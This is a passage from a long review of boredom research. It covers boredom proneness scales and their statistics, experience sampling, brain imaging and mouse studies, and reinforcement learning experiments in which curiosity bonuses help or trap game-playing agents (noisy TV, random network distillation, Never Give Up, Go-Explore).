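The total score is fairly stable. *A German Validation of Four Questionnaires* cites a correlation of 0.83 between English speakers' scores a week apart. It is less clear what the total measures. Factor analysis groups statements whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and a scale that measures a single tendency should produce only one group, or factor. *A Short Boredom Proneness Scale* (Struk, Carriere and colleagues, 2016) notes that earlier studies had found between two and seven. One five-factor version separates a lack of outside stimulation, a lack of inner stimulation, emotional reactions, feelings about waiting and the sense of time. In *Validation of a German version of the Boredom Proneness Scale*, a three-factor model explained only 35% of the variation in 284 people's answers and fit the answers of 571 others poorly. Two people with the same total may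 therefore have different difficulties.

*A Confirmatory Approach to the Factor Structure of the Boredom Proneness Scale* (2005) tried to settle the scale's factor structure by keeping the two factors that were most consistent across six earlier analyses. This produced a 12-item scale, with six statements about inner stimulation and six about outside stimulation. Struk and colleagues argue that these two factors are mostly an effect of the wording. Suppose someone tends to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. They agree that they find it easy to entertain themselves, and also that an exciting enough job would be hard to find. After the researchers reverse-score the first answer, this person seems good at amusing themselves but badly in need of outside stimulation. With enough such people in a sample, the statements split into two groups according to whether agreement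 indicates high or low boredom proneness.

Struk's group therefore proposed an eight-item scale, with statements such as "Much of the time, I just sit around doing nothing". A Chinese study, *Short Boredom Proneness Scale*, found a single factor in this scale. It also found a single factor in the 12-item scale after the researchers reworded the reversed statements, though only 103 students completed that version. But when all the statements are worded in the same direction, people who agree with everything appear prone to boredom. Some researchers still use the 12-item scale, as in *Boredom proneness and short-video addiction among Chinese vocational college students* (2026).

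The Sensation Seeking Scale, by the psychologist Marvin Zuckerman, includes a boredom susceptibility subscale, which makes up ten of the 40 items in the 1978 version. Each item offers a choice between two statements, for example that seeing the same old faces is boring or that familiar friends are a comfort. The subscale measures something closer to a dislike of repetition than to trouble finding something to do. A person who has arranged a varied life could score high and rarely be bored.

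The Multidimensional State Boredom Scale measures how people feel at the moment, including whether time seems to be passing slowly. *Psychometric Analysis of the Multidimensional State Boredom Scale and Its Condensed Versions* reports that the scale was reliable among 1,716 Australian adults, but that its parts may not measure distinct things. Scores also stayed moderately similar over about a week. A measure of a passing state should vary more unless people were in similar situations both times, so the scale may partly measure boredom proneness.

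### How often people are bored

People answering questionnaires have to sum up months or years from memory. Experience sampling avoids this by having them report repeatedly what they are doing and feeling at that moment. In *Bored in the USA*, Alycia Chin and colleagues (2017) collected half-hourly reports from 3,867 American adults over seven to ten days. People reported boredom in 2.8% of the half-hours, or about one half-hour in a 16-hour day, and 63% reported it at least once.

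Boredom was more common when people were working or studying, at school, or with coworkers. Many of these situations are monotonous or difficult, and people are not free to leave them. It was also more common among men, young people, unmarried people and those with lower incomes. Differences in how these groups spent their time explained up to a third of the differences in their boredom. Someone with a dull job might therefore score high on a boredom proneness scale without being unusually easy to bore.

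### What goes with boredom proneness

Boredom proneness is most closely linked to low self-control. *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?* (Bieleke, Ripper and colleagues, 2022) cites correlations between −0.61 and −0.74 with self-control, which means that the two traits share roughly 37% to 55% of their variation. This overlap makes it hard to tell which trait is responsible for the other things associated with boredom proneness.

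Bieleke's group also asked 636 people online how often they did each of 19 things, which fell into four clusters. Boredom proneness correlated at 0.53 with harmful behaviour such as uncontrolled eating, at 0.48 with risky behaviour such as reckless driving, and at 0.45 with excessive use of television and similar media. It correlated at −0.44 with beneficial behaviour such as exercise.

Other studies have linked boredom proneness to lapses of attention, symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), depression, problem gambling and drug use. Yakobi and Danckert (2021) review this work in *Boredom proneness is associated with noisy decision-making, not risk-taking* and point out that almost all the evidence on risky behaviour comes from self-reports.

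These correlations have several possible causes. Someone who can't concentrate will probably find more things boring, but long boredom may also wear down concentration. Depression could lead to boredom or follow from it. The questionnaires also overlap. A depressed person might well agree with the statement on a boredom questionnaire that they often sit around doing nothing, which does not mention boredom. People who like to present themselves favourably may understate their boredom, gambling and drinking, which would make all three appear more closely related than they are.

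Behavioural tests do not automatically solve these problems. Seiler and Dan warn that response biases make it hard to compare different people's self-reports, but also cite evidence that self-reports predict real-life outcomes better than behavioural tasks do.

### Are easily bored people more curious?

Seiler and Dan report correlations between trait boredom and trait curiosity ranging from about −0.3 to +0.5. Easily bored people are somewhat less curious than others at the low end of this range and considerably more curious at the high end. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, even between two studies of 50 people each.

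The choice of questionnaire could explain part of it. A person who is tired of seeing the same faces will probably also say they enjoy new experiences, but a person who sits around doing nothing may not. Curiosity scales also vary. The Curiosity and Exploration Inventory covers both motivation to seek new knowledge and willingness to embrace the unpredictable, but a bored person might welcome a surprise without wanting to study anything.

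Other personality traits may also hide a positive link between boredom proneness and curiosity. People who are open to new experiences tend to be more curious and less prone to boredom, so openness lowers the correlation between the two. If openness correlated at 0.5 with curiosity and at −0.3 with boredom proneness, and boredom proneness and curiosity were uncorrelated overall, they would correlate at about +0.18 among people who are equally open.

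*Are Boredom Prone Individuals Creative and Curious About Their Environment?* (Hunter, Abraham and colleagues, 2018) reports that, with overall personality controlled for, boredom-prone people were more motivated to seek new experiences and to find answers to things they did not understand, but were not more creative. These motivations were self-reported, so the finding does not show that boredom-prone people explore more.

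### More exploration or less consistent choices

Yakobi and Danckert gave 404 people online a choice between two buttons, one with fairly steady payouts and one with more variable payouts. People could first try both buttons as often as they liked at no cost. They then made 100 choices for money and saw the payouts of both buttons after each choice, so they could not learn anything new by switching.

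Boredom-prone people switched more in the second stage, though they did not sample the buttons more in the first. Switches rose by about 8% for each point on the seven-point boredom scale. In a replication with 420 people, they rose by 13% per point after adjusting for self-control. At those rates, someone who scored 5 would switch 26% to 44% more often than someone who scored 2.

This looks more like inconsistent choice than exploration. An agent with a larger exploration bonus should have sampled more while there was something to find out. Switching once there was nothing left to find out is closer to acting at random. The sampling result is not conclusive, though, because an easily bored person might want to know more about the buttons but tire of pressing them sooner.

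People may also have switched buttons for variety, since in both experiments those who switched more were less bored than their boredom proneness alone would predict. But they rated their boredom only after the game, and people may have switched more because they were enjoying it.

In a further experiment, 413 of the same people chose repeatedly from four decks of cards. Boredom-prone people again switched more, and a model of their choices suggested that they learned more slowly from recent results. However, boredom proneness, current boredom and self-control together explained only 1.9% of the variation in learning rate. People saw the result only for the deck they chose, so some of the switching in this game could have been exploration.

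None of these games gave good evidence that boredom-prone people take more risks, although such people reported taking more in Kılıç and colleagues' first study. Yakobi and Danckert suggest that inconsistent choices can be mistaken for a taste for risk. Suppose a cautious person picks the risky option 30% of the time. If they chose at random on a third of their turns, they would pick it about 37% of the time, even though their taste for risk hadn't changed.

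Evidence from other tasks is thinner. In the picture-choosing experiments by Seiler and colleagues, avoiding the monotonous button correlated at 0.28 with one subscale of the Boredom Proneness Scale. With only 49 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5, and the researchers were examining many correlations. Avoidance correlated more dependably with how bored people were at the moment, at 0.30 in the first group and 0.32 in a second group of 53. In foraging games where people searched a grid of letters for words or a virtual landscape for berries, boredom proneness was higher among people whose way of searching did not suit their usual style of pursuing goals. This does not show that boredom-prone people searched more widely.

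### Why frequent boredom may not help

Bieleke and colleagues argue that a boredom proneness score does not capture how strongly someone wants to escape boredom or what they do about it. People with high scores therefore might not do well, even if boredom helps people to move on. The researchers measured the urge to escape and the responses to boredom separately in 636 participants. One set of statements covered the urge to avoid or escape boredom, such as "When I feel bored, I must do something about it immediately". Two other sets measured whether people responded to boredom in useful ways, such as trying to be productive, or in harmful or pointless ones.

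| | Correlation with boredom proneness | Correlation with urge to escape boredom |
|---|---|---|
| Useful responses | −0.36 | 0.20 |
| Harmful or pointless responses | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Boredom proneness and the urge to escape correlated at only 0.18. People with a stronger urge to escape reported slightly more of both kinds of response, which fits the idea that boredom pushes people towards change without determining which change. Boredom-prone people mostly reported worse responses.

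People who get bored often therefore don't necessarily respond to boredom effectively, and high scores on the questionnaires may even be more common among those who respond poorly. One person might get bored six times a day and find something better to do within five minutes each time, while another gets bored once and stays bored for three hours. The first spends at most half an hour bored, but the second is more likely to agree with a statement on the eight-item scale about often being at loose ends. A high score could then mean that someone struggles to find something better to do when bored, while people who find it quickly hardly remember being bored.

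The data only partly support this reply. The urge to escape barely correlated with beneficial behaviour such as exercise (0.06), and a small positive link appeared only when the researchers controlled for boredom proneness. They also kept only four of their original 17 statements about the urge, and those four were strongly worded, so the scale may miss milder urges, such as wanting to put down a dull book.

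The larger problem is that Bieleke's group did not measure self-control in this study. One statement about harmful responses describes doing things that are fun despite possible regret, and a standard self-control questionnaire contains a very similar one about doing things that are bad for you if they are fun. The correlation of 0.59 may therefore largely reflect poor self-control rather than anything specific to boredom.

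Experience sampling could test the reply more directly, by recording whether bored people have changed activity by the next prompt and whether they are still bored. If boredom-prone people keep doing the same thing, they are failing to act on the signal. If they change activity as quickly as anyone else but are soon bored again, they are acting on it but have difficulty finding something that holds their interest.

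## Brain studies of boredom and disengagement

Questionnaires depend on people noticing and remembering their boredom. Brain recordings could in principle detect boredom as it develops, and might reveal a signal that makes someone stop what they are doing. Most human studies use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of activity in each part of the brain.

Experimenters must first induce boredom in a person lying in a scanner, usually with a dull film, a repetitive task, or a task that is far too easy. A scan shows only whether activity is higher or lower than in another condition, so the result depends as much on the comparison condition as on the boredom. For example, a dull film differs from rest because there is something to watch, and an easy task differs from a hard one in effort as well as interest.

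### Dull films and the default-mode network

In *Failure to launch*, Danckert and Merrifield summarise an experiment they published in 2016 as *Boredom, sustained attention and the default mode network*. They scanned healthy people during rest, a sustained attention task, a film of two men hanging laundry, and a BBC nature documentary.

The default-mode network is a set of brain regions that tends to be more active when people turn from their surroundings to their own thoughts. It was active during rest, the attention task and the laundry film. The front of the insula, a fold of cortex that helps detect what matters, became less active during the laundry film and more active during the documentary. Danckert and Merrifield think people tried and failed to find something to engage with in the laundry film.

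Merrifield reports in *Toward a Model of Boredom* that during the laundry film and the attention task, insula activity tended to fall when default-mode activity rose. Seiler and colleagues report that the two rose and fell together in the engaging condition.

Gurrieri and colleagues point out that people reported similar levels of boredom during rest, the attention task and the laundry film, even though the link between the insula and the default-mode network differed. The link may depend partly on whether people have something external to attend to, so this reversal may not be a signature of boredom.

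### Boredom compared with absorption

In *Dorsal Raphe Nucleus Down-Regulates Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Experience of Flow*, Ulrich and colleagues compared boredom with flow, the absorbed engagement people can feel when a task matches their ability. In the scanner, 23 male students did 27 half-minute blocks of mental arithmetic, with sums that were very easy, suited to their ability, or too hard.

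*Boredom proneness and inattention in children with and without ADHD* summarises the result as higher blood flow during the easy sums than in the other two conditions in the medial prefrontal cortex (part of the default-mode network), the left amygdala and the hippocampus. The amygdala is important for emotion, so its activity might reflect the unpleasantness of boredom. But the difference could also be due to the flow state lowering activity in these regions, and the title of the arithmetic paper describes the change in the medial prefrontal cortex this way. Half a minute is also a short time to become bored, so activity during the easy blocks may partly reflect low effort.

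*Role of the right anterior insula for the emergence of flow* reports a study of 41 people that measured how closely activity in the insula followed activity elsewhere in the brain. The front of the right insula was more closely linked to parts of the prefrontal cortex during flow than during boredom or overload. This fits the theory that engagement peaks at a middle level of difficulty. But a weak link could mean that a task is too easy or too hard, so it would not be enough to decide whether to make the task harder or easier.

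### Paying to avoid boredom

Other experiments found more insula activity during boredom. Mathiak, Klasen and colleagues (2013), in *Neural networks underlying affective states in a multimodal virtual environment*, scanned 13 men playing a shooting game and defined boredom as a long stretch without goal-directed action combined with lowered mood. According to Gurrieri and colleagues, the insula was more active during these stretches, while the hippocampus and the right precuneus, part of the default-mode network, were less active. The hippocampus result is the opposite of Ulrich's.

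*Avoiding boredom* (Mas and Wittmann, 2017) reports the experiment that provides the most detailed evidence, and *Ökonomische Entscheidungen über Langeweile und Neuheitseinflüsse auf intertemporale Entscheidungen* (Dal Mas, 2017) describes it in full. People did three tasks for five minutes each. In the boring one, they saw the same landscape photograph 86 times and judged whether its frame was blurred. In the other two, they saw varied landscapes. One task was to search for a hidden key or lock, and the other was to say whether they liked the picture. Dal Mas ended the session for six of the 41 volunteers because they found the boring task either not boring enough or not much more boring than the others.

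The remaining 35 people received €6 and made a series of choices about what to do next, knowing that seven of the choices would count. When they chose between two tasks, they picked the boring one 17.5% of the time it was available, compared with 60% or more for each of the others. They could also pay to hear a moderately interesting piece of music instead of doing a task, and they were willing to pay more when the alternative was the boring task. People who had found that task especially boring compared with the others tended to pay a larger premium. Differences in interest, effort and pleasantness did not significantly predict the premium.

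Thirty people's scans were usable. The caudate, a region involved in choosing actions to reach a goal, was more active when people paid to avoid the boring task than when they paid to avoid the other two. The midbrain area that contains many dopamine neurons showed no such effect. Among people who paid the largest premiums, the insula was most active when they chose the boring task, which might reflect dread of it. However, these signals concern a decision about what to do later, and nobody in the experiment could leave a task midway.

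The insula, the amygdala and parts of the prefrontal cortex were more active while people did the boring task than while they did the search task. This conflicts with Danckert and Merrifield's result, but the two experiments used different comparisons, and three of the four insula peaks that Dal Mas lists lie further back than the region that became less active during the laundry film. Dal Mas's method of analysis also made the insula likely to appear in the result, although it did not determine whether activity would go up or down. Dal Mas split the scans into 32 patterns of activity and kept one, partly because it included at least two of three regions of interest, one of which was the insula.

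### Electrical recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It locates activity less precisely than MRI but follows it from moment to moment. The most consistent finding in Gurrieri and colleagues' 2026 review is that bored people show stronger alpha waves, a rhythm of about ten cycles per second. Alpha waves also vary with arousal and other brain states, so they are not specific to boredom.

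The evidence on slower theta waves is mixed. In one study in the review, theta waves became more synchronised just before people reported being bored, but in another, boredom reduced theta waves at the front of the head. *EEG Correlates of the Flow State* reports that frontal theta increased during flow in an experiment with 16 students. An increase in theta could therefore accompany either boredom or flow.

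Yuvaraj, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-based functional connectivity patterns during boredom in an educational context*, showed 84 students a nature film of about four minutes and then a ten-minute science lecture. They excluded 11 students who were not bored by the lecture or were bored by the film. In the remaining 73, signals from different parts of the scalp were more closely coordinated during the lecture than during the film. Everyone saw the lecture second, so tiredness could have contributed. The film was meant to be neutral but excited the students, so the difference may reflect excitement as much as boredom.

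The students could stop the lecture after six minutes, and 46% of them did. Comparing those who left with those who stayed might have revealed a signal that predicts leaving, but Yuvaraj and colleagues set out to compare the two videos.

### Dopamine and the insula in mice

Recordings from animals can be more precise, and experimenters can also switch a region on or off to see whether behaviour changes. Yawata and colleagues switched the insula on and off in the mice that gave themselves air puffs more often in an empty chamber. Drugs that silenced the insula reduced the mice's nose pokes in the empty chamber to about the level in the chamber with toys. The 12 mice also moved less, but they made fewer pokes even for the distance they travelled. Stimulating the insula with light at 40 pulses per second made seven mice poke more in the empty chamber, but not in the one with toys.

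Fast rhythms called gamma waves grew stronger in the insula over the 30 seconds before a poke and then returned to normal, as would be expected if boredom were building. But they were stronger in the chamber with toys than in the empty one, and a measure of boredom should show the opposite. Yawata and colleagues suggest that a mouse with toys needs a stronger motivation before it will seek a puff. If so, gamma waves reflect the urge to poke, whether or not boredom caused it.

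Yawata and colleagues also measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning, in part of the striatum in eight mice. Dopamine rose before and during pokes that delivered a puff, but did not change when the hole delivered nothing. When the experimenters delivered puffs that the mice had not sought, dopamine rose briefly and then fell. The later fall was about the same whether or not the mice had sought the puff. The researchers conclude that anticipating the puff may be rewarding even though the puff remains unpleasant.

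However, dopamine does not simply measure how much an animal likes something. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction* reports that dopamine in a neighbouring region of rats' brains fell during unpleasant noise. The drop tracked how long the noise lasted and whether the rats could predict it, but not how unpleasant it was. The rise before a puff might similarly reflect expectation more than pleasure.

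In six mice that had begun poking intensely, dopamine rose less during pokes and the later fall disappeared. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, reduced poking in the empty chamber. None of the 16 mice given naltrexone began poking intensely, compared with seven of the 32 that were not given it.

### Neurons that respond less to what is familiar

Local satiation has a simpler counterpart in single neurons. Many visual neurons respond strongly to a new picture and less strongly each time it reappears, an effect called repetition suppression. Some dopamine neurons also respond to new stimuli and stop responding as the stimuli become familiar. Dal Mas describes a theory in which the hippocampus detects novelty and raises the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons, which may briefly make an animal more responsive to rewards.

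A response that fades in this way resembles a count bonus. It is not the same as boredom, because a weaker response to one picture does not necessarily make anyone want to leave. Like a count bonus, it also may not protect against noise, because the neurons might respond to every frame of static as they would to a new picture.

### Two systems or one signal

Seiler and Dan cite imaging evidence for their view that boredom and curiosity are separate. Boredom involves the default-mode network and the insula, whereas curiosity involves the dopamine-producing midbrain and regions that form memories.

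Curiosity experiments typically show people a trivia question or a blurred picture and measure their response to an answer they want, while boredom experiments expose people to minutes of monotony. An answer gives people more to remember than a laundry film does, so memory regions might respond differently even if a single system controlled both states. The brain activity also doesn't divide neatly between the two states, because the hippocampus was more active during Ulrich's easy sums and dopamine rose before the mice sought a puff.

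If boredom and curiosity were one signal that changed sign, some brain region should become more active as a situation becomes more informative and less active as it becomes more monotonous. The front of the insula did roughly this in Danckert and Merrifield's experiment. But their documentary differed from the laundry film in colour, movement and beauty as well as in information. Dal Mas also found the opposite pattern in other parts of the insula. The evidence does not favour either view. A better test would measure both states in the same people and vary only how much they could learn.

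### From an active region to a state of mind

Many of these interpretations depend on inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region, which is weak evidence when other states activate the same region. Suppose people are bored a quarter of the time, and the default-mode network is highly active in 80% of bored moments and 40% of other moments. In 100 moments, it would be highly active in 20 of the 25 bored ones and 30 of the other 75. Inferring boredom from high activity would then be wrong in 30 of 50 cases, or 60% of the time.

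Default-mode activity is not a reliable sign that someone has disengaged. Bogler, Vowinkel and colleagues (2017), in *Default Network Activity Is Associated with Better Performance in a Vigilance Task*, found that it accompanied better performance on a task that required people to stay alert. Insula activity is not a specific sign of boredom either, since Wolff (2024), in *Effort and boredom shape our experience of time*, proposes that the insula combines feelings of boredom and effort.

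Mind-wandering is the hardest state to rule out, because bored people's minds often wander. But mind-wandering can also be pleasant, and a person enjoying a daydream may not want to return to the task. *Real-time fMRI-triggered experience sampling* describes a method in which a computer monitors either the insula or the back of the default-mode network, and when activity rises, the person answers questions about what they were thinking. Adding a question about whether they wanted something better to do would help separate boredom from daydreaming.

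Boredom is easier to distinguish from low arousal. Merrifield compared boredom with sadness and found that boredom went with increased arousal and reduced attention.

Fatigue is harder to separate from boredom because both grow with time on a task. *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* attributes part of the usual decline in performance to boredom but allows that mental fatigue may also contribute. Experimenters could separate the two by giving some people a rest and others a new task that is just as demanding. The rest should help more if people are tired, and the new task should help more if they are bored.

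### Looking for a signal to leave

A brain signal that turns off curiosity would have to respond to how much a person or animal is still learning, and changes in it should predict when they leave. None of these experiments found such a signal. The human studies mostly averaged activity over whole tasks, and the theta waves that preceded reports of boredom did not show that anyone was about to stop. Activity in the mouse insula comes closer, because it predicted pokes and changing it changed how often the mice poked. But the mice could not leave the chamber, and the experimenters did not vary how much there was to learn.

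Dopamine might carry part of the signal. Dal Mas describes a theory in which the background level of dopamine reflects the average rate of reward, and therefore the opportunity cost of time. To explain why people leave well-paid tasks that teach them nothing, the theory would also need to include an average rate of information gain.

Geana's number-prediction game could directly test whether a brain signal reflects noise rejection or only surprise, if people played it in a scanner with a button for leaving. The experimenters would have to pay the same for learnable and random games. A signal for noise rejection should change once a player has seen enough numbers to recognise that a game is random, even though the numbers remain just as surprising. A signal that tracked only surprise would stay high, as a prediction-error bonus does when an agent watches a noisy TV.

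## Tests of learning agents whose bonuses persist

Researchers write the signal that drives an artificial agent, so they can change the bonus, leave everything else alone and see what the agent does. The best-known tests of this kind date from 2018 to 2020 and use old video games.

### Playing without a score

In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros. In the main experiments, the agents received only a prediction-error bonus, with no points and no signal that a game had ended.

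Many of the curious agents learned to play anyway. They outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the program represented the screen. In Super Mario Bros., they reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, so an agent that seeks surprise also scores points. Losing the last life brings back the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times. Death is therefore "to be avoided only if it is boring". In these games it usually was, because it returned the agent to a familiar beginning, but the bonus would give an agent no reason to avoid a death that led somewhere new.

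The curious agents scored well in large part because game designers usually make new sights appear as a player improves, so novelty and points tend to go together. In games where they did not, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agents could do worse than random play.

### A television and a doorway

Burda's group did not see agents get stuck on randomness in these games, so they built a maze to test for it. The maze had nine rooms and a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents without a bonus never found the reward, while agents with a bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The group then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel.

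The television drastically slowed learning, but some agents still ended up reaching the goal consistently when training ran for long enough. The goal reward gave them an incentive to leave the television, which they would not have had in a maze with no goal.

A purer case turned up by accident in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer moves through underground rooms. Points are rare, and earning them can take hundreds of precise moves. Researchers often make the game repeat the player's previous action at random so that agents can't rely on memorising a fixed sequence. Burda and colleagues' paper on random network distillation describes an agent with a prediction-error bonus that ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Because of the random repeats, the agent could not predict near the doorway whether one more step would take it into the next room. The two rooms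 looked very different, so its prediction error stayed high.

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) reports a cleaner comparison in the same game. An agent rewarded only for prediction errors explored well when the game carried out every action as chosen. When the game repeated actions at random, the agent's exploration stalled almost immediately, while a version designed to discount noise still found most of the rooms. Each had only three runs, but the difference was large.

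Unlike television static, the doorway has only two outcomes, and the agent has seen both many times. A source can therefore trap a prediction-error agent without showing it anything new.

### What random network distillation resists

Random network distillation bases its bonus on how unfamiliar an observation is, so it should fade at the doorway once both rooms are familiar. Burda's group compared it with a prediction-error bonus and with no bonus in six games where points are hard to find. These are the average scores at the end of training:

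| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with the prediction-error bonus did worse than agents with no bonus, while agents using random network distillation beat the average human. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Random network distillation made little difference in Gravitar, Solaris and Pitfall!, so resisting one kind of randomness did not solve exploration in general.

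Agents trained on this bonus alone, with no reward for points, still found more than half of the rooms. They sometimes scored well by interacting with objects, but not consistently, because local satiation left them no incentive to continue once the interactions became repetitive.

Agents that did receive points kept returning to dangerous objects after collecting every reward they could reliably get. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull or passed between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. If so, dangerous situations were among the best remaining sources of novelty once the bonus had faded in safe places.

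An agent can keep earning the random network distillation bonus without exploring if randomness keeps producing new pictures. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a maze whose walls changed colour at random on every step, so an agent was unlikely to see the same picture twice. There was no external reward, and touching a wall ended the run. Agents with random network distillation learned to avoid the walls but not to explore. They could see new pictures just by stepping back and forth between two positions.

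### A bonus designed to outlast familiarity

Never Give Up, the same researchers' agent, explored the colour-changing maze thoroughly. It followed each branch as far as possible and then backtracked, sometimes by dozens of steps. Its episodic bonus depended on features that help predict the agent's own actions, and those features largely exclude wall colours.

The persistence of this bonus seems to have helped most in Pitfall!, a game with 255 rooms and very few rewards. Never Give Up averaged about 8,400 points there, while the same underlying agent with random network distillation scored slightly below zero. Never Give Up explored an average of 46 rooms per run and crossed 14 of them before earning its first points. In Private Eye, it averaged about 100,000 points, compared with 19,500 for the agent with random network distillation. But both agents averaged about 10,400 in Montezuma's Revenge.

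Never Give Up's lifelong novelty factor did not always help. In Pitfall!, a simpler version of the agent averaged about 15,200 points without it and 9,400 with it, although scores varied widely between runs. One possible reason is that the game displays a timer, which can make a familiar room look new. Another is that agents driven by lifelong novelty may linger near danger.

The persistent bonus lowered scores in games where points are easy to find. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, a version of Never Give Up with a single policy and a constant bonus weight scored −9.4, while the same agent without a bonus scored 20.9. The full version, which has 32 policies, largely avoided this problem, scoring 19.6 with the bonus weight set to zero. It still did worse than the agent without a bonus in Breakout and Beam Rider, possibly because all 32 policies share one network.

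Turning exploration off did not always raise scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, the most exploratory policy outscored the one whose exploration bonus had a weight of zero. Scoring above about 16,000 requires reaching the second level, which takes many moves with no immediate benefit, and the policy trained only on points had not learned to make them.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest letting the agent reduce its own bonus weight once exploring no longer improves its score. This would act as a built-in off-switch. They add that it would be difficult because the timing would have to match how fast the agent learns. An agent that learns slowly might need many more runs before a discovery raises its score, and a switch that acted too early would end exploration just before the score improved.

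The weight also matters for bonuses that do fade. In experiments in *Position* (2024), an agent with a large weight practically ignored the task reward until the bonus had shrunk enough. With too small a weight, the agent got trapped and was unlikely to explore new areas. If a bonus with a large weight never shrank, the agent could practically ignore the task reward throughout training.

### Where the game benchmarks stand now

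Comparisons between exploration methods can be misleading because researchers often use different learning algorithms and amounts of training. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) gave several bonuses to the same agent and trained it for 200 million frames with each one. In Montezuma's Revenge, an older pseudo-count bonus did as well as the newer ones. In five of the six hard games, the bonuses did no better than occasional random actions. In easier games, they often lowered the score.

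This is not quite a fair test of random network distillation, because Ali Taïga's group left out some of the original method's techniques and trained for about a tenth as many frames. But the results suggest that better learning algorithms and longer training explain part of the progress researchers had credited to exploration bonuses.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes Go-Explore, a family of algorithms that beat average human scores in all the Atari games that were still unsolved. Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers also gave it information such as the player's position and room number, it averaged about 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one, and explores from there, without using a conventional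 exploration bonus. In the main experiments it returned by reloading a saved state of the game, which is impossible for an animal or a physical robot.

### When the bonus runs out too soon

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) designed the archive in *Go-Explore* because they thought fading bonuses could keep agents from returning to places they had only partly explored. They call this problem detachment and illustrate it with an agent that starts between two mazes. The agent happens to explore half of the west maze first. Random variation in its behaviour then leads it into the east maze, which also offers plenty of bonus, and it explores that whole maze. Half of the west maze is still unexplored, but the agent has already used up the bonus on the path to it. The agent may also have forgotten the way, since neural networks often lose old skills when they train on something new.

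A calculation shows why forgetting matters so much. Suppose the nearest unexplored room is ten moves away and would give a bonus of 1, while every familiar room gives 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to the new room is worth about 0.45, compared with 0.1 for wandering among familiar rooms forever, so an agent that remembered the way would go. But if the agent has forgotten the way and chooses at random among four directions, its chance of making the ten correct moves in a row is about one in a million.

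A detached agent could easily be mistaken for one with global satiation, because it has stopped exploring and the bonus is low everywhere it goes. But there is still a great deal to learn nearby. A bonus that fades in familiar places is therefore a safe way to end exploration only if the agent can still find unfamiliar places.

One remedy is to let the bonus recover. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) discusses Dyna-Q+, an algorithm in which a state's value grows with the time since the agent last visited it. An animal's interest recovers in a similar way after a break. Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that recovery alone would be enough. If the bonus slowly returned everywhere, the agent might use it up in the same order and lose track of the unexplored area again. They argue that the agent needs to remember where the unexplored area is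 and how to get back.

The two mazes are a thought experiment, and the evidence that detachment holds back real agents is indirect. Go-Explore's success fits the theory, but Go-Explore also differs from bonus-driven agents in other ways. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to put an object on a shelf, an agent with a count bonus found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this mainly to a different problem, which they call derailment. The agent never learned to grasp the object reliably, probably because its random exploratory actions kept disrupting the precise movements needed.

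### How long a bonus should remember

Whether a bonus should return in each new run depends partly on how similar the runs are. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) trained agents to cross a series of rooms with walls of lava. The task gave a reward only at the exit, but the agents also received either a lifelong or an episodic bonus for visiting new positions. The experiment varied the number of maps. A score of 1 is close to perfect.

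| Number of maps | Lifelong bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every run | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The lifelong bonus failed with many maps because it counted the top-left corner of a new map as familiar if the agent had visited the top-left corner of earlier ones. This left the agent with little incentive to explore places it had never seen.

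The episodic bonus had the opposite weakness. In a fixed map with several corridors, it averaged 0.10, while the lifelong bonus averaged 0.96. The episodic bonus's results were also very inconsistent. Suppose there are ten corridors, only one has a reward at the end, and each run is just long enough to explore one. An episodic bonus is the same for all ten corridors on every run, so it gives the agent no reason to try a different one. A lifelong bonus shrinks in the corridors the agent has already tried, which eventually leads the agent to the one with the reward.

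What the program counts can matter more than how long it keeps the counts. When Henaff's group counted the game's text messages, such as the one shown when a door opens, instead of positions, the program with the lifelong bonus scored 0.99 even with a new map every run. Unlike a position, a message about a door means much the same in every map.

Multiplying the lifelong and episodic bonuses gave scores between 0.83 and 0.99 in all four situations where the group tested it. Adding them worked less well in a larger set of tasks. Henaff and colleagues attribute this to the lifelong bonus shrinking during training while the episodic one returns each episode, so that the episodic one gradually dominates the sum. When the bonuses are multiplied, lifelong familiarity still affects which places are most attractive.

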